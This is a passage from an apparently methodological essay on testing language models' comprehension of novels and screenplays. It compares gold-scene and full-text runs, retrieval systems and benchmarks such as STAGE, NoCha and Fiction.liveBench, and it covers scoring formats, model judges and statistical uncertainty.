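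The most useful comparison is between a model's answers when it gets only the gold scenes and when it gets the whole story. A model that answers correctly from the gold scenes alone but not from the whole story can do the reasoning, but either doesn't find those scenes or is misled by others. If it fails both times, the extra text isn't the main problem. If it succeeds only with the whole story, the list of gold scenes is probably incomplete.

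A model that answers wrongly from the gold scenes may have reasoned badly, but the reference answer may also be wrong, or the scenes may be hard to follow out of context. To check, the tester can give the same scenes to a careful person and see whether that person can answer. The tester can also split the question into parts that each need one scene, such as "What did Tom see Mara do?" and "Was Tom there when Ines moved the letter?" If the model answers both correctly but still can't explain the accusation, it has failed to combine the two facts.

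The closed-book run provides a baseline for the other runs only if the model is free to guess. In the study by Saifullah and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0% without any text because its instructions were to abstain when it lacked evidence.

### Tracing where the evidence got lost

When a system that works from excerpts gives a wrong answer, the tester should check the excerpts before blaming the model. Saifullah and colleagues did this for their own memory system, which turns each chapter into short records of events, objects, relationships and what each character knows. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 up to 12,000 characters (about 3,000 tokens) of these records, selected in two ways. When a search picked the records that best matched the question, the model answered 89.8% of the 176 multi-chapter questions correctly. When the software listed the records in chapter order and cut the list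 off at the limit, the model answered 35.8% correctly.

On 101 questions, the search led to a right answer and the list did not. For each one, the researchers checked where the necessary fact was.

| Where the fact was | Questions |
|---|---|
| In the list, but after the cut | 84 |
| In the part the model received | 15 |
| Nowhere in the records | 2 |

The full list of records had a median length of 228,000 characters, so the model usually received records from only about the first three chapters. The records lacked the needed fact in only two cases, and the model overlooked or misused it in only 15. A developer who saw only the 35.8% might have tried to improve the records or the model instead of addressing the length.

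Abstentions are another clue to why a model failed. A competing memory system, Graphiti, reached 57.4% on the same questions. The model answered 64 questions correctly with Saifullah and colleagues' system but not with Graphiti. In all 64 cases, Graphiti's excerpts lacked the necessary fact and the model abstained. A model that is allowed to abstain will often do so when evidence is missing, whereas bad reasoning is more likely to produce a wrong answer. This clue is lost if the instructions require the model to answer every question.

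### Gold chapters against all the chapters

Saifullah and colleagues also compared the run with only the gold chapters to one with every chapter up to the question's checkpoint.

| Text given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gold chapters only | 176 | 100% |
| Records picked by the search | 158 | 89.8% |
| All chapters up to the checkpoint | 150 | 85.2% |

The model failed on 26 questions when it had all the chapters, but answered all 26 correctly when it had only the gold chapters. The extra chapters must have caused most of these failures, since the model, questions and scoring stayed the same. Some could be due to chance, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

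The 4.6-point difference between the search and full-text runs is too small to show that either is better (p = 0.24). The published counts of questions on which the two runs disagreed show how much their failures overlapped.

| | Right with all chapters | Wrong with all chapters |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the search | 136 | 22 |
| Wrong with the search | 14 | 4 |

The model failed only four questions both with the search results and with the whole text. In other cases, the search left out evidence that the model could use when it had the whole text, or the model missed evidence in the whole text that the search had picked out. The two averages alone don't show whether the methods fail on the same questions.

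It is unclear how long the full text was. Saifullah and colleagues give its median length as about 80,000 tokens, which they say is roughly seven times as many as the search returned. But the search returned at most 12,000 characters, or about 3,000 tokens, so 80,000 tokens would be about 27 times as many. If the figure is actually in characters, the model received only about 20,000 tokens. The experiment would then show that a strong model can miss evidence even in a fairly short text, but it would not test book-length texts.

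The questions may also have made the evidence easier to find than usual. Five of the eight published examples name a chapter. One asks what reversal occurs in a governess's role between chapters 3 and 9. The answer is that she torments the heroine in chapter 3 and begs her for help in chapter 9. The question reveals where to look and that the two chapters contrast. A model that has both chapters only has to describe the contrast, so a perfect score on questions like this is limited evidence about harder reasoning.

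The result also holds for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which answered 175 of the 176 questions correctly from the gold chapters but only 84.1% with the records from the search. All of these runs used the private books, so other researchers can't repeat them.

### What happened when *STAGE* retrieved the right scenes

Results are less encouraging on the 5,010 cross-scene questions in *STAGE*. In its best retrieval set-up, a search by both wording and meaning gives the model eight excerpts of at most 600 tokens each. The model answers in its own words, and a judge model marks the answer right or wrong. Each model tried every question five times, and GPT-5.5 had the highest average accuracy, 62.5%.

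The *STAGE* team looked more closely at four of its eight models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its three middle columns group the questions by how many of their gold scenes were among the excerpts.

| Model | No script | No gold scenes (626 questions) | Some gold scenes (1,368) | All gold scenes (3,016) | All questions, with excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.9 | 29.4 | 53.7 | 72.9 | 62.5 |
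| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.8 | 29.7 | 52.9 | 72.2 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.5 | 29.9 | 51.7 | 71.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.2 | 29.9 | 51.3 | 71.3 | 60.8 |

Even when the excerpts included all the gold scenes, 27% to 29% of the answers were wrong. The paper describes this as limited reasoning with all the relevant evidence supplied, but the team only sorted the questions afterwards by which scenes the search had found. It did not do a gold-evidence run, in which the models would be given the gold scenes alone.

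The difference matters because the excerpts usually contained other scenes, which could mislead a model, and because a long scene may be split over several excerpts. One of those excerpts might be enough for the scene to count as found, even if the decisive lines were in another.

The questions in the three groups also differ. A search is more likely to find all the gold scenes when there are few of them and they share words with the question, and such questions are probably easier to answer too. Adding the missing scenes may therefore close only part of the gap of about 27 points between complete and incomplete evidence. To measure how much they help, a tester would have to add them to the excerpts and ask the same questions again.

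For some questions, the gold scenes seem to be sufficient but not all necessary. The models answered about 30% of the questions correctly without any gold scenes, and more than half with only some of them. Qwen3-235B scored 29.9% without gold scenes but only 11.2% without any script. These two scores come from different sets of questions, but the gap suggests that other scenes often contain some of the same evidence.

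### Memory, repeated attempts and the whole screenplay

Changing the names in *STAGE* had little effect on scores. With excerpts from the renamed scripts, GPT-5.5 scored 61.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.8% and Qwen3-235B 61.4%. Each model scored within 1.3 points of its score with the original names, and the margins of error for these differences include zero.

In the closed-book runs, which gave the models no script or answer options, changing the names lowered all four models' scores by 1.4 to 3.1 points. Chance could explain differences of this size. The models still answered between 9.8% and 17.0% of the renamed questions correctly, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest.

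Another model, Kimi 2.6, received the whole screenplay and averaged 50.6%. Because Kimi was not tested with excerpts, this result doesn't show that excerpts work better than the full text. A fair comparison would give the same model both kinds of text, as Saifullah and colleagues did.

Kimi answered 62.7% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts, 12 points above its average. For GPT-5.5 with excerpts, the gap was only 2.5 points (65.0% against 62.5%). So Kimi often got a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, while GPT-5.5 tended to fail on the same questions every time. This may be because GPT-5.5 saw the same excerpts each time, so another attempt couldn't supply a missing scene.

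Reading the answers can also show what went wrong. In one case, Kimi had the whole script of a film in which a creature bursts out of a character's chest, but it explained the event as a nightmare or flashback. The event is described plainly in the scene, so the evidence was available and clear. In another case, the failure began with the search. A retrieval system had to find what comes just before FN-2187 rescues Poe, but it returned a nearby sequence about an exploding X-wing instead of the one in the corridor where stormtroopers lead Poe in handcuffs.

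### Which questions depend on retrieval

A tester can also change only the retrieval system, keeping the model and questions the same. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-235B answered correctly at least once in five attempts. The combined search is the one already described. LightRAG retrieves from a graph of people, things and their relations, and A-RAG searches the text at several levels of detail.

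| Question type in *STAGE* | Questions | Combined search | LightRAG | A-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a scene | 1,207 | 74.8 | 54.0 | 41.7 |
| Understanding a character | 1,103 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Causes and motives | 1,041 | 57.0 | 56.2 | 47.4 |
| Time | 766 | 45.4 | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| Development of the story | 597 | 49.9 | 48.9 | 31.0 |
| Roles and relationships | 296 | 78.1 | 84.5 | 80.1 |

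Scores on questions about finding a scene varied by 33 points depending on the retrieval system. A developer who used A-RAG might have concluded that the model was bad at these questions, although the same model did well with a different retrieval system. Scores on questions about time varied by only about three points and stayed below 50% with every system, so retrieval is probably not the main difficulty there.

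The combined search found all the gold scenes for only 182 of the 766 questions about time (24%), compared with 60% of all questions. On those 182, the four models averaged between 45.1% and 48.9%, with Qwen3-235B the lowest. Qwen3-235B answered 45.4% of the 766 correctly at least once, so its average over all of them can't be higher than that. Across all question types, its average was about three points below its at-least-once score. If the same holds for questions about time, it averaged about 42% over the 766, and finding all the gold scenes raised its score by only a few points.

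This is the best evidence in *STAGE* that models can fail even when they are given the right scenes, but it doesn't prove that they can't reason about time. With 182 questions, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The excerpts may also have been out of order, which Karpinska and colleagues blamed for poor results when they tested models on excerpts.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

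Saifullah and colleagues found almost no failures once the model had the right chapters, while *STAGE* reports that more than a quarter of answers were still wrong. The studies tested mostly different models, but both included Gemini 3.1 Pro. It answered 99.4% of the questions correctly from the gold chapters and 71.9% when the gold scenes were among the excerpts. The choice of model therefore can't be the main explanation for the gap, although the two studies may have run Gemini with different settings.

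The kind of evidence Gemini received is a more likely explanation. In one study it received only complete gold chapters, while in the other it received eight short excerpts that contained the gold scenes among other material. A whole chapter also includes the passages around the decisive lines, which can show who is speaking or why a remark matters.

The way Saifullah and colleagues selected their questions also favours high scores. Claude Opus 4.8 vetted the questions before it was tested on them, so any it couldn't follow could have been removed. Gemini's near-perfect score shows that the remaining questions don't depend on some peculiarity of Claude's, but the vetting might have removed questions that no strong model could answer. In *STAGE*, people made the final decision on each question, so hard questions were more likely to be kept.

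Finally, the scoring rules differ. Saifullah and colleagues accept an answer if it contains at least half of the important words in the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "Tom saw Mara hide the letter and doesn't know that Ines moved it". The answer "Tom saw Ines hide the letter and doesn't know that Mara moved it" would pass because it uses the same words, even though it swaps the two women. In *STAGE*, the judge had instructions to reject an answer that leaves out a required part, reverses the order of events or adds an unsupported premise. These rules are most likely to give different results on questions about time and cause.

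The judge's mistakes probably explain only part of the gap. The judge agreed with human raters on 93% of a sample of 500 answers, but it marked as wrong more than 27% of the answers with complete gold scenes.

The two results are therefore compatible. The gold-chapter experiment is good evidence that other chapters can keep a strong model from finding the evidence it needs, because the model answered the same question correctly without them. It is weaker evidence that reasoning is no longer a problem, given how the questions were chosen and scored. *STAGE* suggests that models still reason incorrectly on some questions, especially those about time, but it can't show how many without a gold-evidence run. Running the *STAGE* questions with only their gold scenes, and scoring both sets of answers with the same strict judge, would settle much of the disagreement.

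### Changing only the length

Comparing accuracy on the gold scenes with accuracy on the whole book tests only two lengths. Testing at several lengths shows whether accuracy falls gradually or drops at a particular length. Gupta and colleagues' NovelHopQA and Hamilton and colleagues' TLDM, described earlier, both found lower scores on longer texts, but the scores for long and short novels come from different books and questions. A better test keeps the question the same and varies the amount of text around it.

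Karpinska and colleagues tested the effect of length with the short-story collections in NoCha. Models judged the same claims twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection, and generally did worse with the collection. Since the claims were the same, the likely cause is the added stories. The experiment used models from 2024. Added chapters of a novel could do more harm than the same number of added stories, because another story usually has other characters and doesn't change the facts of the first, while another chapter may show the same letter in a different place.

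A tester can build a similar experiment from a novel. The shortest version contains only the gold scenes, and each longer version adds other scenes in their original positions, up to the whole book. In the letter story, the tester could make two versions of equal length, one with scenes added before scene 1 and the other with scenes added between scenes 1 and 9. The gold scenes would be further apart in the second version. If the model fails only on that version, distance matters more than the total amount of text.

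This method doesn't suit questions such as "Does anyone tell Tom about the move before the guests arrive?", because removing any of the scenes in between takes away evidence.

The shortest version also provides a baseline for comparing models. A model that falls from 95% to 80% as the text grows still has a higher final score than one that falls from 75% to 73%, but it has lost more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI progress, cites 2025 work by Yang et al. (not the team behind EvolvTrip) that separates a model's long-context ability from what it already knew. One model rose from seventh place on raw scores to first on long-context ability. The drop from the baseline is the better measure of whether length causes failures, but someone choosing a model to read novels would still want the one with the higher final score.

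### Fiction.liveBench

Fiction.liveBench measures this loss for stories. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a platform where writers share and discuss their work. To answer them, a model must understand what characters think, follow the order of events and work out what the text implies. Each story comes in several lengths, from close to the shortest possible version up to the original, and every version keeps the key details. The leaderboard shows each model's average score across all the stories at each length.

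Each question is its own control because it stays the same while the story gets longer. But shortening a story can also change how hard it is to understand. If the short version of the letter story reads "Ines moved the letter to the desk while Tom was away", it states directly what the original might only imply through details such as an envelope, a blotter and an empty hall. A lower score on the original may then be partly due to its less explicit wording. Removing whole scenes and leaving the others unchanged would avoid this problem.

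The Decoder's 2025 news report *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* described o3 as the first model to score 100% at about 120,000 tokens (the report gives the length as 128,000). Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 90.6%. A model can't get that score by answering 36 questions once each, but 29 right answers out of 32 would give it, so perhaps only 32 questions counted at this length. The two models would then differ by three questions.

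A perfect score on 36 questions also doesn't rule out weaknesses, because a model that is right 95% of the time would answer all of them correctly about one time in six.

Chance affects a model's score at any given length. In results that The Decoder reported later in 2025, o3 was perfect on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and less accurate at 16,000 and 60,000. It did better at about 120,000 tokens than at 60,000, so length alone can't explain the lower scores. A June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro dipped at 8,000 tokens and then recovered. Testers should therefore look for a decline that continues over several lengths and ignore a single low score.

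At 192,000 tokens, o3's accuracy dropped sharply while Gemini's stayed above 90%. The drop is too large to dismiss as noise, but o3 may have run out of room rather than failed to understand the story. Its context window holds 200,000 tokens, while Gemini's holds a million. A text of 192,000 tokens leaves o3 only about 8,000 for the question, its step-by-step reasoning and the answer. If it normally uses more than that, it will do worse even if it understood the story. Testing o3 at 150,000 or 170,000 tokens would help to separate the two explanations.

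By mid-2025, the benchmark no longer reliably separated the best models at about 120,000 tokens, but it still did at 192,000. Stanford HAI reports that the input length at which leading models reach 80% on Fiction.liveBench and MRCR grew roughly 250-fold in nine months. The leading models of late 2026 are probably close to the ceiling at every length the 2025 results cover. If so, small differences between their scores mean little. The test can still be useful for small models, or for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse at long texts.

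High scores on Fiction.liveBench are also compatible with the low scores for questions about time in *STAGE*. The leaderboard combines questions about beliefs, chronology and inference into one score per length, which could hide that a model lost most of its points on one kind. With only 36 questions, separate scores for each kind would be based on about a dozen answers, too few to locate a weakness.

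## Scoring the answers and reading the score

A score depends on the form of the answers and on how the tester marks them, even when the questions stay the same. A tester could ask "Why does Tom accuse Mara?" with four options, replace the question with one true claim and one false one, or let the model answer in its own words. A model would probably score differently in each format, even with the same grasp of the story.

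| Format | Score from guessing | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Four options | 25% | The options help the model rule out wrong answers |
| Single true-or-false claims | 50% | A model that can't judge the claims still gets half of them right |
| Minimal pairs, with credit only for two right verdicts | 25% | A model that understands most of a claim gets nothing for the pair |
| Free answer, marked by shared words | Close to 0 | A right answer in other words loses marks |
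| Free answer, marked by a model | Close to 0 | The judge misreads the answer or relies on a faulty reference |

Most benchmarks use multiple choice because it is efficient, but Hamilton and colleagues note that researchers increasingly see it as an unreliable measure of comprehension. Scores are also hard to compare across formats because the chance of guessing correctly varies. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest at random will average 70% on four-option questions. It would need to know only 40% to get the same score on single true-or-false claims.

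The instructions on NoCha's project page also require the model to answer "false" if any part of a claim is false, which can encourage it to look for small faults in claims with several details. One true claim describes a ghost named Clover as benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted the other details but rejected the claim because it is never stated outright in the novel that she is entirely benevolent. A reader can infer her benevolence from what she does, such as playing music to cheer up the heroine.

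### The arithmetic of pairs

In 2024, GPT-4o correctly judged 77.5% of NoCha's true claims and 75.9% of its false ones. If its errors on the two claims in a pair were independent, it would get both right in 0.775 × 0.759 = 58.8% of pairs. Karpinska and colleagues found that it did so in 55.8%. The table gives the same calculation for other models, in percent.

| Model | True claims right | False claims right | All claims right | Pairs right if errors were independent | Pairs right |
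|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 75.9 | 76.7 | 58.8 | 55.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2 | 64.7 | 73.4 | 53.1 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.2 | 78.8 | 68.0 | 45.1 | 40.2 |
| Command R | 59.3 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 31.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-10M, verdict only | 77.5 | 18.7 | 48.1 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| Always "true" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Gemma-10M came fairly close to always answering "true", which scores 50% on claims and 0% on pairs. It scored 48.1% on claims, about what coin flipping would score, but its 7.5% on pairs shows that it hardly distinguished true claims from false ones.

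All the models scored lower on pairs than independent errors would predict. GPT-4o's 617 pairs suggest why.

| | False claim judged correctly | False claim judged wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| True claim judged correctly | 344 | 134 |
| True claim judged wrongly | 124 | 15 |

GPT-4o gave both claims the same verdict in 258 of the 273 pairs it failed. A model would do this if it recognised the event but missed the detail that separates the two claims. Command R had no strong overall preference for "true" or "false", but it gave both claims the same verdict in about 73% of pairs, so it scored below the 25% expected from coin flips.

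The prompt can also change a model's preference for answering "true" or "false". Command R+ judged 58.7% of true claims and 49.2% of false claims correctly when it had to explain its reasoning first, but 34.6% and 75.3% when it had to give only a verdict. Reports of pair scores therefore need to include the wording of the prompt.

### Free answers marked by shared words

The easiest way to mark free-form answers is to count the words they share with a reference answer. One common measure, F1, is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both answers. Suppose the question is why Tom suspects Mara, and the reference is "He saw Mara hide it". The correct answer "He watched her conceal it" shares two words with the reference and scores 0.4, while the wrong answer "He saw Ines hide it" shares four and scores 0.8.

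*LiteraryQA* (Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli, 2025) tested several marking methods on a cleaned-up set of questions about 138 books. Two of the researchers rated seven models' answers to 500 questions. The table shows how closely each method's ranking of the models matched the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Marking method | Agreement with the human ranking |
|---|---|
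| F1 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words | 0.06 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms and word stems | 0.44 |
| Three judge models with the reference answers | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| The same judges with a summary of the book as well | 0.52 to 0.69 |

With only seven models to rank, these figures are imprecise. The 95% interval for the best judge runs from 0.33 to 0.98, so the order of the judges is uncertain. But F1's failure is easy to see in individual models. NExtLong-8B had the highest F1 score and the lowest rating from the judge Prometheus 2, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had the second-lowest F1 score and the highest rating. The reference answers average about four tokens, so a model that answers in a full sentence loses marks for the extra words.

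The summary helps because it lets a judge accept a correct answer that the reference doesn't contain. It may help less with cross-scene questions about small details, which summaries often omit. For those, a tester could give the judge the gold scenes instead.

Counting shared words works better when the answers are names. In *CUS-QA* (2025), a test of local knowledge, system rankings from such measures on text questions correlated above 0.85 with human judgments, probably because many answers were names. A tester could therefore use these measures for "Who moved the letter?" but should avoid them for "Why does Tom accuse Mara?"

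### Checking a model judge

*STAGE* compared its judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two human raters on 1,000 outputs. The judge agreed with the raters' final consensus in 90.3% of cases, close to the 91.7% agreement between the two raters before they settled their differences.

The effect of a judge's errors depends on their direction. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is wrong about 7% of answers. If it errs at the same rate on right and wrong answers, the reported score will be about 59%, because most of the errors cancel out. If it errs only by rejecting right answers, the score will be 53%. Testers should report the two kinds of error separately. They should also check whether the judge favours one model's style, since the leading models in *STAGE* are only about a point apart.

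DeepSeek-V4-Pro also built the story maps behind the *STAGE* questions. If it misread a scene while building a map, it could make the same mistake when marking an answer. Human review of every question reduces this risk, and a second judge from another developer could check a sample.

Judges are less reliable on matters of interpretation. According to Liu and colleagues, they rank story-writing systems much as people do, but agree only weakly to moderately with people on individual stories. People don't agree closely on such ratings either. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings, while a typical person's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with those of the other two.

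### Right answers with wrong explanations

A model can also give the right answer for a bad reason. Three of the NoCha researchers checked the explanations for 293 correct verdicts, using seven books they had read.

| Model | Explanations checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 77 | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69 | 21.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 46 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 60 | 45.0% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 41 | 65.9% |

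These figures probably overstate how often the models were right by luck, because some errors didn't affect the verdict. Claude 3 Opus correctly accepted a claim that one character admits to having had the same dream as another. It cited the right line but was wrong about who had just rescued them. GPT-4o made a more serious error about a murder mystery. It correctly rejected a claim that the book gives no early hint of how the first victim dies, but it cited a bloodied handprint and a dripping weapon as evidence. Those details come from the narrator's general remarks about how mystery novels begin, and the victim in this book was poisoned.

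Checking explanations is expensive because the checker has to know the book, and every new model produces new explanations. Karpinska and colleagues paid second readers $285 to judge 152 claims, or just under $2 each. At that rate, checking one explanation for each of the 2,002 claims would cost about $3,750 per model, more than the dataset cost to make.

Software can do some of the checking. GPT-4o supported another correct verdict with a quotation in which one character grabs another by the neck, but the sentence isn't in the book. A text search would catch this, leaving people to check whether the genuine quotations support the verdict. Minimal pairs also catch some bad reasoning without extra work. One model cited early hints about a death when judging the true claim but wrote that there were none when judging the false one, so it got no credit for the pair.

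### How uncertain a small test is

On a test of 36 questions, the size of Fiction.liveBench, a model that answers 35 correctly scores 97.2%. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives a range of 91.9% to 102.6%, which is impossible. For a perfect score, it gives no uncertainty at all. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found in simulations that such intervals are too narrow on small tests. They recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

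(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

p is the share of correct answers, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is 85.8% to 99.5% for 35 correct answers out of 36, and 90.4% to 100% for 36 out of 36.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same book usually aren't. A model that confuses two characters may get every question about them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors with and without accounting for this dependence. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for it made the standard error about three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%.

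The effect can be large for novels because each book usually has many questions. For a model that scores 60% on a test with 30 questions on each of ten books, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points either way if the answers were independent. A correlation of only 0.1 between answers about the same book would raise it to about 11 points.

A tester can allow for this by resampling books:

1. Draw ten books at random from the ten in the test, putting each one back after it is drawn, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
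2. Calculate the score on all the questions about the drawn books.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*STAGE* resamples whole films in this way. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests models on strategic games, resampling whole groups of trials made the intervals for individual models a median of 4.1 times wider.

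Resampling works poorly with only a few books, because a small sample may not represent the variety of books the test is meant to cover. Adding books therefore usually helps more than adding questions about the same ones. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that only a Bayesian model that estimated how much accuracy varied between groups gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

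### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which removes much of the noise caused by some questions being harder than others. Suppose model A gets 160 of 200 questions right and model B gets 148, a difference of six points. Treating the scores as separate samples gives a margin of error of about eight points, so the difference could be due to chance. But if the models disagree on only 20 questions, and A is right on 16 of those, the margin is about four points. Both calculations assume that the questions are independent, so a test with many questions per book also needs resampling for this comparison.

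Small differences on leaderboards are often not statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for testing this, reanalysed one public comparison and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

### One attempt or the best of five

A best-of-five score counts a question as correct if any of five attempts is right, which makes guessing much more effective. Five independent guesses include the right answer 76% of the time on four-option questions (1 − 0.75⁵) and 97% of the time on true-or-false claims. The score is therefore useful only for free-form answers, where lucky guesses are rare.

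A best-of-five score can hide large differences in reliability. With the combined search in *STAGE*, Qwen3-235B got 63.7% of questions right at least once in five attempts and averaged 60.8% per attempt. With LightRAG, it got 60.9% right at least once but averaged only 43.9%. The two retrieval systems have similar best-of-five scores, but someone who asks each question once would get far more wrong answers with LightRAG.

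Averaging over several attempts gives a more stable score, but five answers to one question don't count as five questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, going from one attempt per question to four halves the variance of the score. More attempts can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

### What a human score means

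A human score is useful only if it uses the same scale as the model's. NoCha's human score of 97.4% is for single claims, on which GPT-4o scored 76.7%. The gap is therefore 21 points, half of what it would be if the human score were compared with GPT-4o's pair score.

The human figure also comes from only six books, with one new reader for each. Even if the 152 claims were independent, the interval would run from 93.4% to 99.0%, and six different readers might have done better or worse. Testers should report how recently people had read the book and whether they could look things up, because a model with the whole text in its context window has an advantage over someone answering from memory.

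When people who know a book score poorly on questions about it, as in CharToM-QA, a model that outscores them might understand the characters better, or it might just be better at predicting a debatable answer key.

### Questions with several good answers

Hamilton and colleagues argue that many narrative questions have a range of good answers. They surveyed 78 benchmarks, 39 of which had data available. All but two of the benchmarks they examined assumed a single right answer. They estimate that benchmarks cover about 27% of narrative tasks well. This estimate counts all the tasks equally, although nobody has established how much each one matters for comprehension.

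The classification has three groups: questions with one right answer, consensus questions, where most answers cluster around a common one, and questions on which readers can defensibly differ. "Where did Mara hide the letter?" has one right answer. "Why did Ines move it?" probably belongs in the group where readers differ.

One way to score such a question is to compare the spread of a model's answers with the spread of readers' answers. Suppose 20 readers explain why Ines moved the letter, and two models each answer the question 20 times.

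| Reason | Readers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| To protect Mara | 60% | 100% | 55% |
| To keep her authorship secret | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| To get Mara into trouble | 10% | 0% | 15% |
| Overlap with readers | – | 60% | 95% |

The overlap is the sum of the smaller percentage in each row. It measures how well a model represents a group of readers. Model B matches the readers much better, but it doesn't necessarily understand the story better. Most readers would repeat their own answer every time, as model A does, and the spread in the readers' answers comes from differences between people.

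A tester could test understanding by asking for the evidence for and against each reason and accepting any reading that the text supports. The tester can't choose which answers to accept by popularity alone, because some readers' answers will be mistakes. Accepting several readings makes marking slower and less consistent, and it is safer to report these questions separately from those with one right answer.

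### Comparing summaries without an answer key

*Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) compares which chapters people and models draw on when they summarise a novel, so it doesn't require written questions. The human summaries are Wikipedia's plot summaries of 150 public-domain novels. Nine models wrote 5,400 summaries of the same novels. Each model summarised every novel with and without the full text, and with and without Wikipedia's advice on writing plot summaries. Another model then matched each sentence of a summary to the chapters it described.

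The table leaves out the runs with Wikipedia's advice, which made little difference to these measures. Average position ranges from 0 at the start of the novel to 1 at the end.

| Summaries | Chapters skipped | Sentences that match no chapter | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 22% | 9% | 0.54 |
| Nine models, with the novel | 27% | 5% | 0.57 |
| Nine models, title and author only | 42% | 23% | 0.53 |

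When the models were given the novel, they skipped far fewer chapters and wrote fewer sentences that matched nothing in it, so they were evidently using the text. But they also drew more on the end of the book than people did, and more than they had when working from memory. The difference in average position is small, but charts for several models show a clear spike in the final part of the novel.

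An ending often explains what came before, so the lean towards endings isn't necessarily a failure of understanding. Wikipedia's summaries are also a limited standard, because there is only one per novel and no measure of how much good summaries differ. The matching adds some error too. On four novels that two people matched by hand, the matching model scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches.

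The method also measures coverage rather than accuracy. A summary could draw on all three gold scenes, reporting that Mara hides the letter, Ines moves it and Tom accuses Mara, without making clear that Tom is wrong. A tester can use the method to find parts of a novel that a model neglects, then write cross-scene questions about those parts to check whether the model understood them.
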